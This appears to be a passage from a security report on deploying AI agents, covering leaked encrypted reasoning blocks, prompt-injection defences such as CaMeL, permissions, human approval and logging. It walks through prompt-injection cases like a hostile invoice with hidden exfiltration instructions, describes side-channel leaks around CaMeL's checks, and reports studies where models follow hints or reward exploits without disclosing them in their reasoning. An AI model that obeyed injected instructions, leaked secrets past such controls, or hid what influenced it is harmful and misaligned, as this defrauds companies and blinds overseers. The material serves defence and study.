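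Sixteen credentials, about one in eight of those in genuine sessions, appeared only in encrypted blocks. TechTalks reports 64, but that figure covers every type of item. A careful search of the visible text could have revealed the other 110 credentials to the user, but removing them there would still have left them in the blocks.

Public records are probably a poor guide to private ones. The researchers suspect that companies' internal logs hold far more sensitive material, but fewer outsiders can obtain them.

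### What providers have changed

All the providers acknowledged the researchers' report, and by August the published attacks no longer worked. But an outsider can't tell whether the providers have fixed the underlying fault everywhere.

OpenAI later said it had closed the path that let someone recover the contents of another user's block, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. It also strengthened protections between users, workspaces, organisations and model families, and added checks that can hold back an answer if it seems to expose hidden reasoning. It has yet to extend these protections to models hosted by its partners, so a company that uses OpenAI's models through a cloud provider should ask whether the fixes apply to it.

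OpenAI described these changes in an account of a campaign to extract its models' reasoning. The campaign began on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI linked the campaign's core participants to Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, and said it had stopped the activity by July 28. The attempts may not have succeeded, and OpenAI found no breach of its databases or stored conversations.

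In July, Moonshot denied that it had built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had saved blocks of Claude's reasoning and recovered the reasoning in new sessions. Panfilov and colleagues found that Kimi K3's answers became more like Claude's when it received a short piece of Claude's reasoning, but they stress that this doesn't establish copying. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, made the same point in The Stack's *Stolen valor*.

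In October, Anthropic said new safeguards had made the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers "10 to 100 times lower", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, gives only the upper end of that range and describes it as a fall in suspected extraction. Anthropic can't count attempts it fails to detect, and its figures imply that some extraction continues. The figures also measure attempts to copy Claude, so they may be of little use to customers judging the safety of blocks they have shared.

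### Binding a block to its context

Panfilov and colleagues propose that providers include the customer's user identity in the associated data $A$. When a block comes back, the provider would compare that identity with the account making the request and reject a mismatch. This would stop one customer from using another's block without requiring the provider to store any reasoning.

Binding blocks to a session is more complicated. The researchers propose a chain in which each new block carries a fingerprint of the one before it:

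$$h_{n+1} = H\big(u \,\|\, s \,\|\, H(\tau_n \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1\big)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $s$ is the session, $\tau_n$ is the reasoning in block $n$, and $\|$ joins pieces of data. The salts are extra values mixed in. The function $H$ produces a short fingerprint that changes if any input changes. The provider would put $h_{n+1}$ in the associated data of the next block. A block copied into an unrelated conversation would have the wrong predecessor, so the provider could reject it.

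A strict chain would limit how the harness can manage a session. Suppose the invoice agent has worked on a dispute for a week. Its harness may shorten the early conversation to save money, try two possible replies from the same starting point, or switch to a cheaper model. Removing even one old block would break the chain. The researchers therefore suggest allowing sessions to branch and guaranteeing only that the remaining blocks stay in order. The provider would keep a small fingerprint of the session to check the order.

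They also suggest that a provider should never accept the same block twice. This fits poorly with the current design, because the customer's software sends old blocks back with each request. The provider would also have to record every block it accepted.

Even a complete chain would not stop users from replaying their own entire conversations. The model also has to process its earlier reasoning to use it, so someone may still prompt it to reveal that reasoning. Customers would benefit most from the simplest part of the proposal, binding blocks to users. This would stop strangers from using their own accounts to read blocks a company has published, even if competitors could still extract reasoning from their own blocks.

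A provider could store the reasoning and send customers only a random identifier. Customers would then have no reasoning blocks to leak, but this approach requires more storage and conflicts with agreements that forbid the provider from keeping data.

None of these bindings protects old blocks, which carry no user or session information. The researchers recommend that providers retire the old keys and refuse any block that depends on them. This would also stop companies from resuming paused tasks. Providers could issue new versions of stored blocks to customers who prove they owned the original session, and accept both formats for a fixed period. Old blocks would remain at risk until that period ended.

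### What to do with blocks already shared

A company that has published agent records should assume that somebody may have read the encrypted blocks before the providers acted, because retiring a key doesn't protect text that an attacker has already recovered.

Raymond (2026), in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, advises developers to check such records for API keys and passwords and change them if necessary. But checking the visible text would miss credentials that appear only in the blocks. It is safer to change every credential the agent could have read during those sessions, including from memory.

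The company should then remove the blocks from public repositories and look for copies in places like support tickets, shared workspaces and evaluation platforms. Deleting the public version will not remove copies that others have downloaded. Exposed personal information is harder to deal with than an exposed password, because people can't change their medical history. The company would need to work out whose data the agent handled and treat that data as possibly exposed.

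For future records, Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing every reasoning block before publication if the agent had access to any private information. TechTalks goes further and recommends removing the blocks before logs leave the company's systems. The harness can still keep the blocks a running task needs, with access restricted as tightly as for a password. Removing those blocks from the live conversation could cause the model to lose track of the task or the provider to reject the request.

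A company should also be careful about reasoning blocks it receives. An employee who wants to continue an agent session found online should start a new one from the visible text, which they can at least check for hostile instructions. Green also warns that users of a company's chat service may try to submit a reasoning block disguised as part of a message. The application should accept only ordinary text from users and add the reasoning blocks itself.

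## Limiting what an agent can do

Written instructions describe what a company wants an agent to do, while an enforced limit is a check outside the model that blocks an action whatever the model decides. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository that contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. If the agent follows those instructions, the repository's rules can still reject the change, and the agent has permission to propose code but not to deploy it. The agent loses some time, but nothing harmful reaches the company's customers.

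A model can't reliably enforce limits on itself, because its output is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. An enforced limit, however, requires somebody to decide in advance what to block, and a rule that stops an attack may also stop legitimate work.

### How CaMeL handles a hostile invoice

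*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans the work without reading untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that can't call tools.

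Suppose an employee asks the invoice agent to pay an invoice emailed by a fraudster posing as Hartwell. The invoice gives a false bank account and contains hidden instructions for the agent to email the vendor list to an outside address.

The privileged model sees only the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Hartwell", date="today")
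invoice = quarantined_model("Find the account, amount and number", email)
request_payment(account=invoice.account,
                amount=invoice.amount,
                reference=invoice.number)
```

CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model. In the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns the three requested values. The hidden text may mislead this model, but the attempt to steal the vendor list fails because the model cannot send email and the program has no step that does.

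The false bank account is harder to stop because payment is part of the plan. The quarantined model returns the fraudster's account number, and separating the two models does nothing to prevent that. CaMeL therefore also labels every value with its sources. If the interpreter computes $y$ from $x_1, \dots, x_k$, then $y$ inherits all their sources:

$$\text{src}(y) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \text{src}(x_i)$$

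The account number came from the email, so its label includes "outside email". Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The company might allow a payment only if

$$\text{src}(\text{account}) \subseteq \{\text{employee},\ \text{vendor record}\}$$

The payment fails this test, so the interpreter blocks it or asks the employee to approve it. If the program had taken the account number from the vendor record, the payment would have passed and the money would have gone to the real Hartwell.

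The payment amount also came from the email. A policy that treated it like the account number would block nearly every payment, because suppliers normally state the amount on the invoice. The company could require the program to take the amount from the purchase order, but then a person would have to handle invoices without an order. The policy therefore determines which attacks fail and how much work the agent finishes.

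### What CaMeL costs

In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Others have since found larger drops in task completion, especially with the policy checks turned on.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with the checks turned on. An invoice agent can't easily do without the checks, because a fraudster can succeed by changing an account number without adding a step to the plan.

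Even without policy checks, an agent loses some ability when it has to plan before it reads any data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with the checks off on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents complete together. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to write better plans, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve.

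CaMeL also takes more computation. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that the average time for a task under attack rose from 11 to 165 seconds with a Gemini model and from 14 to 105 seconds with a Llama model. Delays this long may be acceptable for processing invoices, but probably not for live customer chat.

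### What CaMeL cannot prevent

CaMeL assumes that the employee's request is safe. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into the request, the privileged model reads any instructions in it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in the initial prompt as one of three gaps for enterprise use, along with manipulated output and side channels (indirect signals, such as timing, that reveal a secret).

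Some tasks also can't be planned without reading untrusted text. If an employee asks the agent to follow the payment instructions in an attached document, the privileged model can't write those steps into its program because it isn't allowed to read the document.

An attacker can also influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work through a computer's screen. The planner writes branches for the situations it expects, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. If an attacker disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice, the agent will click on it as planned and open the attacker's website. A policy is hard to apply here because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models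 on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to leak despite CaMeL's labels. When a program changes a variable because of a secret, CaMeL marks that variable as secret. If the program skips the change, the variable keeps its public label, even though the lack of a change also reveals something about the secret. For example, a variable with a public label could reveal that an account balance is above a certain amount, and a later step could email it to an outsider without breaking the policy. They found a second leak in the software that retries a failed plan. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

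Both leaks require an unusual program, and an outsider can't write to the privileged model directly, so the danger to the invoice agent is probably small. It would be greater if the agent took requests from strangers. The leaks show that software can be insecure even when its design is sound.

### What the 2026 successors add

CaMeL protects a single agent, but its protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. CaMeL protected each agent separately. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague over Slack, but a hostile entry in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated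 the whole request as trusted and added a step to email the data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the database entry never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. In a version of AgentDojo for several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

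The averages obscure how few attacks succeeded against the newest models even without a defence. The rate was 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model itself. A company still has to decide whether a guarantee against unknown attacks is worth having its agents complete fewer tasks.

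CaMeL relies on the model to write a working program. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models, 13 of them small, with CaMeL and three other defences that use something the agent's own model writes. It compared these defences with the paper's own design, CapLite, in which ordinary software makes every security decision.

| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per task |
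|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy on permitted tool calls | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A map of planned tool calls | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a list of constraints | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan that software checks | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

A badly written CaMeL program usually fails to run, so the agent fails the task but does no harm. This happened in 68% of cases on one model. If a Progent policy is badly written, it may permit an attack. These policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, while also blocking at least a quarter of the changes the agents tried to make under attack. Larger models did not write safer policies than smaller ones in the same family, but none of the models was a leading commercial one.

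CapLite's model must commit to every action that changes something before it reads any outside text. Software then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other value that determines whom or what the action affects. The invoice agent could act on "pay Hartwell $4,800" but would have to ask for confirmation for "pay this morning's invoice". A company that processes hundreds of invoices is unlikely to want employees to type every amount, so most of its payments would need confirmation.

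The zero in the table follows from CapLite's rules, as long as the software applies them correctly. This result covers only the agent's actions. Xu and colleagues left out 20 attack cases that only tried to insert a sentence into the agent's answer, and CapLite does not restrict the text of messages the agent sends.

Both CaMeL and CapLite can stop halfway through a job. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, reduce this problem by checking CaMeL's whole program before any tool runs. Their software turns the program into a map of every route it could take and tests each route against the company's rules. One of their sample rules is

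$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every route", and "tainted" means the value came from an untrusted source. If a route breaks the rule, the software shows that route to the model, which can write a new plan. Rules can also set an order, such as requiring a manager's approval before the agent accepts a new contract. The software treats loops cautiously, so it may reject safe plans. Some checks depend on actual values and have to wait until the program runs.

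Two other designs suggest that CaMeL's losses are avoidable. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use a programming language that rejects unsafe code before it runs, and report that their system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL across a range of models. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent whose checks are always on. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. AgentDojo has only 16 banking tasks, though, so this result is weak evidence of how the agent would perform at a company with thousands of different invoices.

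### Fixed workflows and the Rule of Two

A company can avoid most of this complexity by letting the model do less. In a fixed workflow, developers write the steps and the model only fills in set fields. To pay an invoice, for example, software would fetch it, the model would extract the invoice number and amount, and software would compare them with the purchase order and request payment to the account on record. A hostile invoice could still make the model extract a wrong number or amount, but it couldn't make the workflow send an email or use a new tool.

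The workflow lacks most of what makes an agent useful. If a supplier combines two orders on one invoice, the software stops unless its developers planned for that. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers who present this loss of flexibility as a deliberate trade-off. Their designs resist prompt injections by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

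Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by having a person approve its actions.

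The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers harmful actions that leak no data. A payment counts as a change, so the invoice agent has all three properties and shouldn't work unsupervised.

The company could split the job into two sessions. The first would read the email and fill in a form, and the second would see only the form and make the payment. This works only if the form has no room for free text, since a "notes" field could carry the fraudster's instructions into the second session. The second session also could not check the email if something looked odd.

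An agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. For example, an agent that reads web pages and sends messages could be tricked into sending fraudulent offers in the company's name, even with no access to private data. The rule also does little to prevent overreach, because an agent can exceed its task without reading any hostile text.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests narrowing a property when removing it would make the agent useless. For example, an email agent could read messages only from trusted senders or write only to approved recipients. Restricting recipients is more practical for the invoice agent, because a company must be able to receive bills from new suppliers.

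### Identity, credentials and the scope of a task

The designs above control how text affects an agent's plan, while other limits restrict what the agent's requests can do once they reach a company's systems.

First, an agent needs its own identity. If the invoice agent works through an employee's account, the payment system can't distinguish the agent's requests from the employee's, and the company can't suspend the agent without also locking out the employee. OpenAI recommends an identity that combines facts such as what software the agent consists of, where it is running and which task it is doing. The system should also be able to identify whom the agent is acting for.

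With that information, a system can allow only what the employee, the agent and the task all permit:

$$P_{\text{allowed}} = P_{\text{employee}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

In the earlier example of an update agent that deleted firewall logs, the employee who asked for the deletion had no right to delete them. A system that checked only the agent's permissions would allow the deletion, but one that checked all three would block it.

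OpenAI describes how this can work. When an employee starts a task, the company's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that records the employee, the agent and the purpose. Each time the agent needs access to a system, its software exchanges the token for a narrower credential that soon expires. The invoice agent might be allowed to read Hartwell's record for ten minutes, with no access to other vendors' records.

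Short-lived credentials mainly limit the damage from theft. A credential that expires after ten minutes may be useless by the time someone finds it in a log, while a password valid for a year could still work. But an attack can take less than ten minutes. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes an incident reported by Microsoft in which an attacker's AI agent went from searching for exposed credentials to extracting data from a store of secrets in five minutes. Expiry also doesn't help much when a prompt injection has misdirected the company's own agent, because the agent can keep obtaining new credentials for its task.

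The scope of the task matters more in that case. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical German manufacturer that hires a software vendor to organise one customer's engineering drawings. The vendor's account reads thousands of files overnight, as it should, and then requests another customer's drawing. A monitoring system that flags unusual volume would register only one more file. A file service that has a record of the vendor's assignment can refuse the request without anyone having to determine whether the cause was an attack, a mistake or an agent.

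Someone has to translate each of an agent's tasks into permissions, and Christodorescu and colleagues show how quickly this becomes difficult. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by now it has read text from outsiders that could influence the choice of permissions. Restarting with an empty context would be safe but would discard the agent's work.

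A company can't simply rely on the agent's model to set the permissions, because Progent's results show how that can go wrong. For repeated work such as paying invoices, people can write the permissions once and test them. Agents that handle a different request every time will often have broader permissions than any one task needs.

### Isolation and outgoing traffic

An agent that writes and runs code can do things that no tool's designer intended. Isolation confines that code to an environment with only the files, programs and network connections the task requires. If the invoice agent opens a malicious attachment there, the attachment can't read files on an employee's laptop or alter another agent's memory.

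Isolation depends on the software that provides it. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to have no internet access but found a way online. Isolation also can't prevent harm from actions the company allows, so an isolated agent with a payment tool can still pay the wrong person.

Limiting outgoing traffic reduces the ways data can leave. The usual method is a list of approved destinations, which fails when data leaves through an approved service, as in EchoLeak. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers use a more selective method for web links, preventing agents from automatically opening any address that isn't already in a public index of the web. If an attacker puts a stolen account number into an address, that address will be new and won't be in the index. However, the agent also can't automatically open some legitimate private links, such as a supplier's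 personal link to an invoice.

Some developers also let an agent browse without the user's credentials. The agent can then search for public prices, but it can't download an invoice from a supplier's customer portal.

### Which limits would stop the subscription renewal

In OpenAI's renewal scenario, the agent pays an approved vendor an acceptable amount to keep a document-signing service running. No attack is involved. The table shows how the main controls would affect that payment.

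| Control | Would it stop the renewal? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to sign contracts | Perhaps | The agent may not recognise the renewal as a contract |
| Separate agent identity | No | It shows who made the payment but does not forbid it |
| Short-lived credential | No | The payment takes only a few seconds |
| Isolated execution | No | The agent uses a tool the company gave it |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Only sometimes | They help if the agent renews through an unapproved website |
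| Approved vendors and payment limits | No | The renewal meets both conditions |
| Permission to pay approved vendors | No | The scope is too broad |
| Permission to pay only invoices that match a purchase order | Yes, unless an order exists | Nobody has ordered the renewal |
| Plan made before reading other material | Usually | The agent learns about the expiry after the plan is fixed |
| Approval for every new commitment | Yes, if software can recognise one | The decision goes to a person |

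Most standard security controls fail here because they check who is acting, where the code runs or how much money is involved. The purchase-order rule works because it records a decision that someone in the company has already made. It would also block a genuine emergency renewal. In that case, the agent should stop and ask for authority. OpenAI recommends granting any extra permission for a limited time, so that one urgent renewal doesn't leave the agent able to sign contracts indefinitely.

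### How often people approve by habit

CaMeL, CapLite and the Rule of Two all leave the decision to a person when their rules can't settle a case, which helps only if the person reads the request.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. It had earlier reported that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. These figures come from one company and mostly concern programmers, who can often undo a bad change.

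A careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were appropriate, so the figure doesn't show that people approve by habit. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be more useful, but neither figure measures it. A company could estimate that share by occasionally inserting harmless test requests that look improper, such as a payment to an account that doesn't match the vendor record, and counting how many are approved.

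Habit is likely to weaken human review. Willison notes that CaMeL's developers listed user fatigue among its limitations, and that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requests people passively click through may create only the illusion of oversight. It adds that when several agents work in parallel, no one can realistically review each output.

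The number of requests is part of the problem. Suppose the invoice agent makes 200 tool calls a day and asks an employee to approve each one. At 20 seconds per request, the employee would spend more than an hour a day on approvals, without enough time to check any purchase order. If the agent asks only about the four calls with serious consequences, the employee could spend five minutes on each, or 20 minutes in total.

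For the invoice agent, those consequential actions would include changing a vendor's bank details, paying more than the limit, accepting a new contract and sending confidential records to a new recipient. The agent could read a purchase order or draft a reply without requesting approval, provided it can't send what it drafts. Reading a sensitive record can still be consequential, so the company has to restrict access to personnel files separately.

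An approval request should state what will happen, which resource it affects and where any money or data will go, as OpenAI recommends. For example, a manager can make a more informed decision from "Renew a 12-month contract for $2,400, no purchase order found" than from "Allow payment tool?" Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should write this description from the actual tool call and the company's records, because a misdirected agent could write a reassuring summary of a fraudulent payment.

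The payment system then has to verify the approval itself. If it requires a manager's authenticated approval for a specific invoice, it will reject a message like the "GO" in the Hugging Face incident. It should also tie the approval to the full invoice, so the agent can't avoid requesting approval by splitting the payment into three.

A second model can review an agent's approval requests before they reach a person. OpenAI treats this review as advisory and says it should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically. The review could still save time by pointing out an unusual detail, but if the model is usually right, people may become even more likely to approve requests without checking them.

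### What official and industry guidance recommends

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May 2026 guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the US agency CISA and their allies, divides the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design or configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread through connected systems, and unclear accountability. The agencies advise companies to start with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. They also put containment and the ability to reverse an action ahead of efficiency.

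The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, divides the subject more finely:

| Area | OWASP's categories |
|---|---|
| The agent's goal and behaviour | Goal hijacking; rogue agents |
| Tools and permissions | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse; unexpected code execution |
| Outside components | Supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Memory and communication | Memory and context poisoning; insecure communication between agents; cascading failures |
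| People | Exploitation of human trust in agents |

The list helps a company check whether it has overlooked a type of failure. But an invoice department can't use the list's order to decide what to fix first, because that depends on what the department's agent can access.

NIST's work is less complete. Its summary of responses to its request for information, described earlier, records what companies and researchers recommend. NIST also has an initiative on standards for agents, and Eurasia Review reports that it has proposed work on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to them. In September, the Australian agency published further guidance on the software that connects models to tools and data, again recommending restricted access and oversight. None of these initiatives creates a mandatory global standard.

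The agencies, OWASP and the developers largely agree that agents should have few permissions and their own identities, that their actions should be recorded, and that a person should approve serious actions. Much of this advice comes from decades of experience with conventional software. That experience is a good reason to follow the advice, but it doesn't show how well the measures work when software chooses how to reach a goal.

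The evidence for these controls is uneven. Researchers have tested CaMeL and its successors on thousands of simulated attacks, but few companies have publicly described their experience with them. Companies have long used separate identities and short-lived credentials for ordinary software, but the studies described here don't measure their effect on agents. The evidence for human approval has the largest gap, because almost all the guidance relies on it and the available figures don't show how many harmful requests people catch.

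A company can test some of this advice on its own systems. Eurasia Review suggests filling a controlled collection with harmless records, including some outside the agent's agreed assignment. The agent should finish its task without unnecessary delay, and the system should refuse every request for records outside the assignment before revealing their contents. The same exercise would work for payments, with a test renewal placed among the invoices. The company should also count the legitimate invoices the agent fails to pay, because OpenAI warns that controls that make ordinary work too difficult can push employees towards tools the company doesn't manage.

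## Logs, reasoning traces and incident response

Suppose the Hartwell fraud described earlier succeeds. A fraudster's email leaves a false bank account in the invoice agent's memory, and three weeks later the agent pays $4,800 into it. When Hartwell asks why it hasn't received its money, the company has to find out what the agent did and what led it to the wrong account.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

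The bank statement shows only a transfer. To explain it, an investigator needs to know who requested the work, which agent and task made the payment, what the agent had read, what exact tool call it made, which policy decision allowed the call, and what effect the call had. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats a sequence of actions as the unit of harm, which fits this case because the payment looks ordinary on its own.

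*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recording that an action happened from recording enough for an investigator to reconstruct it. A log entry may show that an agent queried a database, but without the search terms and results, nobody can tell what the agent learned. The paper also describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but not that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, the agent changed the text, and a person approved it. Without those details, an investigator can't tell whether the email was normal or an attempt to get around the check.

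One missing field can make a whole rule impossible to check. For a rule $\pi$ and a log $\mathcal{L}$, there are three possible results:

$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) \in \{\text{comply},\ \text{violate},\ \text{undecidable}\}$$

If managers must approve payments above $5,000 but the log has no field for approvals, the result is "undecidable" for every such payment, however many other events the log contains.

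Running an agent again can't reliably replace missing records of an incident. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Gruber and Hilgert installed the personal assistant OpenClaw on a test machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. They found the richest evidence in the session transcripts, which held the conversation, the reasoning and the tool calls. But they warn that the same inputs can leave different traces, so a second run may not show what happened in the first. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that manipulated text may exist in the context only briefly, so the harness has to record it at the time.

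### A sample record

The table shows what a useful record of the Hartwell payment might contain. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and number | 3 June, 09:14:32; record 17 of task 2291 |
| Requested by | Employee 1182, accounts department |
| Agent | Invoice agent, with software and model versions |
| Task | Pay invoices due this week that match a purchase order |
| Parent task | None; no other agent delegated this work |
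| Material read | Invoice HW-5521 (outside email); purchase order 7730; memory note 88 (from task 2107, 13 May) |
| Tool call | Request payment to Hartwell, $4,800, account ending 3306 |
| Policy decision | Allow under payment rules, version 12: approved vendor, amount below $5,000; no comparison with the account on record |
| Approval | None needed |
| Result | Payment system accepted transfer 60418 |
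| Effect | $4,800 left the company's account |
| Link to record 16 | Fingerprint 9c4e… |

Most of these fields are on OpenAI's list of the minimum a company should collect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the parent task so that investigators can follow work delegated from one agent to another.

The investigator can largely explain the fraud from the record, without guessing at the model's reasoning. Memory note 88 traces back to task 2107 and the fraudster's email, and the policy decision shows that nothing compared the account number with the vendor record.

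The list of material read shows what the agent had available, but not what it used. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness and found that agents may act even when the decisive evidence is missing. The agent may therefore not have checked the invoice against purchase order 7730, even though the order is in the record.

An investigator also has to trust that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank log protection from none, through logs that only accept additions, to records that are chained and digitally signed. In a chain, each record carries a fingerprint of the one before it, as in the proposal for encrypted reasoning blocks, so changing record 16 would break the link in record 17. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate the fingerprints, so the company should also sign the records or keep a copy that the agent and its administrators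 can't change. Delay is a weak reason to leave this protection out, since checking each action in advance and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in Nian and colleagues' tests. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed had any protection of this kind.

### Does a reasoning trace show why an agent acted?

The company may also have the agent's reasoning trace, which might contain the sentence "The accounts team confirmed the new account, so I will use it." This sentence may not explain why the agent acted. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) points out that a trace can do the computation behind an action, leave notes for later decisions, or describe a decision without causing it.

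Much of the evidence comes from experiments with hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. They then checked whether the trace mentioned this:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

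Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that when models used hints to answer questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time. These results made many researchers doubt that traces could be used for oversight, but both models are now old.

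Young ran a similar experiment in early 2026 on 12 open models, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

Models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those citing a professor and 35.5% of those claiming that the model had given the same answer before. The false memory in the Hartwell case most resembles the last type. If these exam results carry over to office work, an agent may often follow such a memory without mentioning it in its trace.

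Investigators would probably learn less from asking the agent for an explanation than from reading its trace. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers.

All these percentages depend on the scoring method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The highest figure came from combining a keyword search with a panel of language models, and the lowest from using a single model to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by another. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% in Young's main results therefore can't be read as an improvement on the earlier 39%, especially since Young's hints were also more explicit.

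### Easy decisions and hard ones

Traces seem to reveal more when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. The models followed simple hints without disclosing it more often than chance would explain. The excess was 3 percentage points for the best models and 38 for GPT-5.5. When using the hint required a calculation, the models followed it at close to the baseline rate.

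In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two large open models. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from a model's internal activations long before it appeared in the trace, so the model had in effect settled on an answer and kept writing. On difficult science questions, the traces reflected more genuine reasoning.

There is also direct evidence that a trace can influence what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* swapped the written reasoning between agents with different histories, and the agents' next actions matched the reasoning they were given rather than their own histories. Filler text of the same length did not provide the same benefit as the model's own reasoning.

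Accepting an account number from a memory note is easy and requires no calculation, so an investigator should expect the trace to be less informative about that decision than about a long attempt to reconcile a disputed bill.

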